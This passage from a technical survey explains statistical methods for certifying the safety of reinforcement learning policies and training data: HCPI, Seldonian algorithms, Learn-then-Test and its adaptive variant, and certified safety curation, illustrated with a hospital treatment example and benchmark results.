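Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh used this idea in high-confidence policy improvement (HCPI) in 2015. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) describes a version of the procedure. The user supplies logged episodes, the policies that produced them, a minimum acceptable return and a failure probability $\delta$. The algorithm uses a small part of the log as a training set to choose one candidate policy, and the larger remaining part to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's return, for example by importance sampling. If the bound meets the minimum acceptable return,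 the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the hospital keeps its present policy.

The algorithm searches for the policy with the best predicted return among those likely to pass the test. Policies far from the physicians' choices have wide confidence intervals, so the search tends to select policies close to those choices. The degree of caution is determined by $\delta$ and the amount of data instead of a separate penalty. The predictions can be too optimistic, though, because they use the same training data as the search.

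Seldonian algorithms, which Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019, apply the same design to any harm that the user can define. The user writes a function $g$ that is positive when a policy is unacceptable, such as $g(\pi)=J_c(\pi)-\kappa$ for a cost budget. The algorithm must satisfy

$$\Pr_D\big[\,g(\pi_D)\le 0\,\big]\ge 1-\delta,$$

and returning no policy counts as meeting the condition. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which follows this design, chooses a candidate with one part of the data and uses the other part to calculate an upper confidence bound on $g$.

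A hospital may care about several outcomes. *SNPL* (2025) extends HCPI to a main goal and other outcomes that must not get worse. It picks the candidate with the best estimated result on the main goal among those that appear not to worsen the other outcomes. It then tests that candidate on the held-back data and returns to the baseline policy if any lower bound is below zero.

### The price in data and refusals

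Data in the calibration set can't be used to train the policy, and a test on a small calibration set often rejects good policies. The earlier candidate policy gives treatment A 90 per cent of the time over five decisions, and 10,000 logged stays provided about 843 effective stays for evaluating it. Suppose this policy raises survival from 80 to 84 per cent, and the hospital requires a lower 95 per cent bound on survival above 80 per cent. The table uses a normal approximation and treats effective stays as ordinary ones.

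| Share of log held back | Effective stays in the test | Chance that the candidate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 674 | 88% |
| 50% | 421 | 72% |
| 20% | 169 | 41% |

With a fifth of the log held back, the hospital would reject this better policy more than half the time, so a rejection doesn't show that a policy is unsafe.

The result also depends on the type of confidence bound. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) compares its method with two versions of HCPI, one with finite-sample confidence intervals and one with a t-test. The t-test, like the calculations in the table, assumes the average is roughly normal. A finite-sample interval has to allow for the largest possible importance weight, which is $1.8^5\approx 18.9$ in this example. With Hoeffding's inequality and 8,000 test stays, the margin is 26 percentage points, so the estimated survival rate would have to exceed 106 per cent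 for the candidate to pass.

Sharper inequalities reduce this margin. Far more good policies pass the t-test, but its failure rate is only approximate, and it is least reliable when a few stays have very large weights. The strict version can be of little practical use. In the grid experiments described earlier, a method based on HCPI performed best at a setting that removes nearly all of the guarantee.

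After a refusal, the hospital may want to test its second-best policy on the same calibration set, but that brings back the problem of repeated tests. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) keeps the existing policy in use, collects new data with it, and starts another search. The new data keep each test valid, but if every round allows a 5 per cent risk of error, the risk of at least one error over many rounds is higher.

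### Corrections for several tests

A hospital that wants to test several policies can make each test stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted failure probability by the number of tests, so if the total is 5 per cent and there are 20 tests, each is run at 0.25 per cent. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it stays within 5 per cent however the tests depend on each other.

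The correction makes the test more likely to reject a safe policy. Suppose the hospital could observe 100 episodes under each policy and considered a policy unsafe if more than 10 per cent of its episodes involved a violation. A single test at the 5 per cent level allows at most four violations. Correcting for 20 policies lowers the limit to two. A policy with a true violation rate of 3 per cent passes the single test 82 per cent of the time, but passes the corrected test only 42 per cent of the time.

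*StepCOPS* (2026), which selects among language-model policies, uses this correction with logged data. Training, hyperparameter choices and caps on importance weights must all be final before anyone uses the calibration set. The method splits the log by whole episodes so that no episode has steps on both sides. It gives each of $K$ candidates an error level of $\delta/K$ and calculates a lower bound on a low quantile of the candidate's scores. With 100 calibration episodes, a 10 per cent quantile and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is the fifth-lowest score for a single candidate and the third-lowest for each of 20 candidates.

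Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing $\delta$. The hospital chooses the testing order before looking at the test data, for example from the most to the least conservative setting. It tests each policy at the full 5 per cent level and stops at the first failure. Suppose the first 12 policies are safe and the 13th isn't. The hospital can approve an unsafe policy only if the 13th passes, and the probability of that is at most 5 per cent, however many policies come after it.

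The order matters because a failure at the start ends the procedure. Starting with the most conservative policy suits a log from careful physicians. But if the physicians exceed the cost budget, that policy should fail because it copies them, and the hospital would never reach a safer one later in the sequence.

*CSPI-MT* (2024) tests several policies of a simpler kind, such as treating every patient whose risk score is above a cutoff. HCPI tests only one cutoff, and that cutoff often fails the test when outcomes are noisy and the improvement is small. CSPI-MT calculates lower bounds that hold simultaneously for several cutoffs, so another cutoff may pass even if the most promising one fails.

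### Learn-then-Test

*Learn then Test* (LTT; Angelopoulos et al., 2021) turned these corrections into a general method. The user lists candidate settings $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K$ and chooses a limit $\alpha$ on the risk $R(\lambda)$, the average loss under setting $\lambda$. This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the penalty in CQL. For each setting, LTT tests the hypothesis that $R(\lambda_i)>\alpha$.

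The result of each test is a p-value, which is small if the observed losses would be unlikely for a setting that exceeds the limit. LTT applies a correction such as Bonferroni or fixed-sequence testing and returns a set of approved settings $\hat\Lambda$ with

$$\Pr\big[\hat\Lambda \text{ contains a setting with } R(\lambda)>\alpha\big]\le\delta .$$

The statement covers every approved setting at once, so the hospital can pick the one with the highest estimated return, or choose on any other grounds, without another correction. This control of risk doesn't depend on how well the original model fits (*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, 2021).

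In supervised learning, one labelled calibration set is enough to test every setting, but a treatment log records only the results of the treatments physicians chose. To apply LTT to trained policies, the hospital therefore has to either estimate their losses with a method such as importance sampling or run the policies.

Farzaneh and Simeone focus on settings that a user can change after training, such as decision thresholds, partly because large models are too expensive to train repeatedly. A conservatism parameter usually takes effect during training, but the hospital can still use the method to choose its value if it trains one policy for each candidate value before testing begins.

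### Stopping tests early

Ordinary LTT requires the user to fix all the tests and their length in advance (King's College London, 2025), so a hospital couldn't abandon a policy that was clearly doing badly and move the remaining episodes to a better one. *Adaptive Learn-then-Test* (Zecchin, Park and Simeone, 2024) allows this by replacing p-values with e-processes, which measure evidence as it builds up.

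*Conformal Calibration* (2025) explains the underlying idea with roulette. If someone can make money on average at a roulette wheel, the wheel isn't fair. A hospital could similarly start with one imaginary unit of money and bet that a policy's violation rate is below 10 per cent. Each episode without a violation multiplies the money by 1.1, and each violation multiplies it by 0.1. If the true rate is 10 per cent, the average multiplier is

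$$0.9\times1.1+0.1\times0.1=1 .$$

The money then doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. If it reaches 20, the hospital can approve the policy. Reaching 20 takes 32 episodes without a violation, compared with 29 for a test of fixed length. One violation cancels the gains from about 24 good episodes. The test is slightly longer, but the hospital can check the result after every episode and stop whenever it wants. With 20 candidates, a Bonferroni correction would raise the target from 20 to 400, which takes 63 episodes without a violation.

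Adaptive LTT can also control the false discovery rate, a looser standard that limits the expected share of unsafe settings among those approved. This allows more approvals, but it isn't a good basis for choosing a single policy. At a rate of 10 per cent, an average of one in ten approved policies could be unsafe, and the hospital might pick an unsafe one because it had the highest return.

Zecchin and colleagues tested their method on choosing prompts for language models and on what they call online policy selection for offline reinforcement learning. They report that it performed as well as LTT with only a fraction of the testing rounds. The method can use held-out data or real-world tests, but the reinforcement learning experiment relied on new rollouts, so it doesn't show that a hospital could choose a policy from its log alone. The guarantee covers only the policies approved at the end.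 Stopping early reduces the number of patients treated under bad candidate policies, but doesn't limit the harm to them in advance.

### Testing a training set

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) avoids new rollouts by testing logged episodes. The method selects episodes that appear safe, tests how many of them are unsafe, and trains a policy to imitate the selection. A labeller judges which clip in each pair of short clips is safer, and later whether each of 200 complete episodes exceeded the cost budget, so the method doesn't need a recorded cost for every step.

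The comparisons train a value function $V(s)$ that gives safer states higher values. The model assumes that the probability of judging clip 1 safer than clip 2 is

$$\sigma\Big(\sum_{s\in\text{clip 1}}V(s)-\sum_{s\in\text{clip 2}}V(s)\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The score of an episode is the average of $V$ over its states. Values of single states are unreliable because the comparisons involve only sums, but many of the errors cancel out over a whole episode.

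Selecting whole episodes also preserves safe behaviour that lasts for many steps. Suppose a fifth of the logged hospital stays come from doctors who always take the safe action, and in the rest doctors take it 70 per cent of the time at each of 20 decisions. Overall, doctors take the safe action 76 per cent of the time. If the state doesn't record earlier actions, a policy that copies this average gets through all 20 decisions safely only 0.4 per cent of the time, even though more than a fifth of the logged stays were safe. Giving safe actions 20 times as much weight raises this to 73 per cent, but the chance of getting through 1,000 decisions safely is still almost zero. Imitating only the completely safe stays gives a policy that is safe over any number of decisions.

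Next, the method chooses how many episodes to keep. It draws the 200 episodes at random from the log, and the labeller answers yes or no for each. It uses fixed-sequence LTT to test 12 thresholds in order, from one that keeps the top 15 per cent of episodes by score to one that keeps the top 70 per cent. Each test checks whether at most a quarter of the selected episodes are unsafe ($\alpha=0.25$), with a failure probability of 10 per cent ($\delta=0.1$).

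About 30 of the 200 labelled episodes will be in the top 15 per cent. If exactly a quarter of the selection were unsafe, the binomial distribution gives a 9.8 per cent chance of finding four or fewer unsafe episodes among the 30, and a 20 per cent chance of finding five or fewer. So at most four of the 30 may be unsafe. The method itself uses the hypergeometric distribution, which is exact because the log is finite and the labeller never judges the same episode twice.

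Suppose three of the 30 are unsafe, so the first threshold passes. The second threshold keeps the top 20 per cent of the log, which includes about 40 labelled episodes, and allows six unsafe ones. If six are unsafe, it passes too. The third has about 50 labelled episodes and allows eight unsafe ones. If ten are unsafe, it fails, and the method stops and returns the top 20 per cent of the log as its certified training set.

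If the first threshold fails, the method uses the 200 labels to calculate a lower confidence bound on the share of safe episodes in the whole log. It then keeps the highest-scoring episodes, up to that share of the log, and reports the selection as uncertified.

Refusals are common because fixed-sequence testing certifies nothing if the first test fails. A selection in which 20 per cent of episodes are unsafe meets the target, but with 30 labels it has only about a 26 per cent chance of passing. Bonferroni would be stricter. With 12 thresholds, each test would have a level of 0.83 per cent, and a selection would pass only if at most one of the 30 labelled episodes were unsafe. On PointGoal1, a robot navigation task, Haroon and Fleming found that fixed-sequence testing produced a certificate in 65 per cent of repeated label draws, compared with 30 per cent for Bonferroni.

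### Results on fifteen tasks

Haroon and Fleming tested the method on 15 tasks from DSRL, with five training runs for each. The average cost was within the budget on 12 tasks. Imitating the whole log stayed within it on only two. Imitating every episode that was truly within the budget also did so on 12 tasks, but needed a label for every episode.

The method issued certificates on only four tasks, so eight of the 12 successes came from uncertified selections. Those eight successes are evidence that the filter works on this benchmark, but not that the certificate caused them. A classifier trained directly on 200 labels, without clip comparisons, succeeded on 11 tasks, but those labels could not then provide a valid test because they had been used for training. The main benefit of the comparisons is that they leave all 200 labels for the certificate.

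The certified data also helped CDT, the sequence model that takes a target cost as an input. On eight navigation tasks, CDT trained on the whole log exceeded the budget at every target, even when the target was a fifth of the budget. On CarGoal1, where the budget is 25, lowering the target from 25 to 5 hardly changed the cost, which stayed at about 38 to 41. The table shows average costs, with rewards in brackets, for the four tasks that had certificates.

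| Task | Budget | CDT, whole log | CDT, certified data | Imitation, certified data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 20 | 5 (2,756) | 1 (2,048) | 3 (2,104) |
| Walker2d | 20 | 1 (2,712) | 3 (2,686) | 2 (2,652) |
| CarGoal1 | 25 | 36.9 (26.1) | 6.8 (7.5) | 8.4 (8.5) |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 36.8 (20.2) | 5.4 (5.2) | 8.8 (7.5) |

Haroon and Fleming repeated the CDT experiment with three certified selections per task and three training runs per selection, and all 36 runs stayed within the budget. But CDT was already safe on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, so only the other two tasks provide evidence that certified selection can make an unsafe CDT safe. On those tasks, staying within the budget reduced CDT's reward by more than 70 per cent, and simple imitation of the same data achieved a higher reward.

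The rescue also depended on a strict enough $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.40$, eight tasks had certificates, but CDT stayed within the budget on only 14 of 24 selections. CDT is designed to achieve high returns, which the unsafe episodes in these data often have. Imitation, which averages over the whole selection, stayed within the budget on 22 of the 24.

### A certificate for data, not for the policy

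The certificate limits the share of unsafe episodes in the training set, but not the set's average cost or the cost of the policy trained on it. Suppose the budget is 25, a quarter of the selected episodes are unsafe, and the rest have an average cost of 10. If the unsafe episodes have an average cost of 60, the overall average is 22.5, but if they average 100, it is 32.5, which is over budget.

A policy can be much less safe than the data it was trained on, as happened on Swimmer, another simulated robot. The method issued no certificate there, but only 14.5 per cent of the episodes in its fallback selection were unsafe, well within the 25 per cent target. Policies trained on that selection had an average cost of 59, against a budget of 20. A larger selection with the same scores led to a cost of 15, so the policy may have needed more data rather than cleaner data. Even when Haroon and Fleming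 trained only on episodes within the budget, the average cost on Swimmer was 37.

The bound on the policy's cost is too loose to use. If imitation errs by an average of $\epsilon$ per step and no step costs more than $c_{\max}$, the policy's cost exceeds that of the selected behaviour by at most $2T^2c_{\max}\epsilon$ over $T$ steps. With 1,000 steps and costs of at most 1 per step, $\epsilon$ would have to be 0.00001 for this bound to be 20.

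On certified tasks, the method can also discard the lower-return half of the selected episodes before training, as it did for the main results. The certificate applies only to the selection before this cut, and the share of unsafe episodes could rise from 25 to 50 per cent if they all had high returns. Costs stayed within the budget on the four certified tasks. On CarRun, a certified task outside the 15, the same cut led to an average cost of 10.7, over the budget of 10, because one of the three training runs reached 30.

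The failure probability also needs careful reading. The theorem states that

$$\Pr\big[\text{a selection is certified and more than } \alpha \text{ of it is unsafe}\big]\le\delta .$$

The log is fixed here, and the probability is over which 200 episodes the labeller judges. The theorem limits wrong certificates as a share of all possible draws, including draws that produce no certificate. Someone who already has a certificate needs to know the share of issued certificates that are wrong. Haroon and Fleming measured both shares by repeating the draw 2,000 times for each task and trained value function.

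| Task | Certificate issued | Issued and wrong | Share of certificates that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 4.3% | 7% |
| Walker2d | 49% | 0.2% | under 1% |
| CarGoal1 | 33% | 4.2% | 13% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 4.7% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 4.7% | 100% |

The third column is below 10 per cent on every task, as the theorem requires. On PointGoal2, none of the thresholds meets the target, so the method almost never issues a certificate, and every one it does issue is wrong. A hospital with one set of labels would see only its certificate, not how rarely the method issues one, so the paper recommends estimating that rate on the same log. If the rate is 50 per cent, at most 20 per cent of certificates can be wrong. The estimate comes from the same 200 labels, and it was too high on tasks where certificates were rare, which is where users most need to know that a certificate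 may be wrong.

In these experiments, the benchmark's cost function supplied all the comparisons and labels. Wrong clip comparisons would make the scores worse without invalidating the test. Mistakes in the 200 yes-or-no labels would be more serious, because the theorem assumes those labels are correct.

Haroon and Fleming also ran each trained policy for 2,000 new episodes and calculated an upper confidence bound on its average cost. On ten of the 15 tasks, the policies from all five training runs had bounds within the budget. This test gives the stronger guarantee, but it requires new interaction with the environment. The test also revealed differences between policies that don't show up with the filter. On PointCircle1, three of the policies had costs of about 5 to 7, while the other two had costs of 28 and 59 against a budget of 25.

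### What remains for people to set

The methods certify different things, and most of them still need several choices by hand.

| Method | What it certifies | Data for the test | Set by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCPI | A policy's average return is above a minimum | Held-back logged episodes | Minimum return, $\delta$, split of the log |
| Seldonian algorithms | A chosen measure of harm is within its limit | Held-back data | Measure, limit, $\delta$, split of the data |
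| LTT | Every approved setting has a risk of at most $\alpha$ | Held-out data or rollouts | Candidates, $\alpha$, $\delta$, correction |
| Adaptive LTT | The same, with early stopping | Rollouts in the reinforcement learning experiment | The same, plus rules for betting and for choosing tests |
| Certified safety curation | At most a share $\alpha$ of a training set is unsafe | 200 labelled episodes from the log | $\alpha$, $\delta$, thresholds, training settings |
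| Tests of trained policies | One policy's average cost is within the budget | 2,000 new episodes per policy | $\delta$, largest possible cost |

In HCPI and Seldonian algorithms, the user mostly sets preferences with a clear meaning, such as a minimum survival rate. These methods need a log that covers the new policy well enough for a useful estimate. Certified safety curation doesn't need that coverage for its test, because its guarantee doesn't apply to the new policy.

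Its $\alpha$, too, is only partly a preference. A hospital would be unlikely to choose a level that allows a quarter of its training episodes to be unsafe. Haroon and Fleming call 0.25 the practical level for their method because 0.10 almost never led to a certificate and 0.05 never did. With 30 labelled episodes above the first threshold, a target of 5 per cent would fail even if all 30 were safe, because that would happen 21 per cent of the time if the true unsafe share were 5 per cent. Passing would take at least 45 labelled episodes above the threshold, all safe, or about 300 labels in total.
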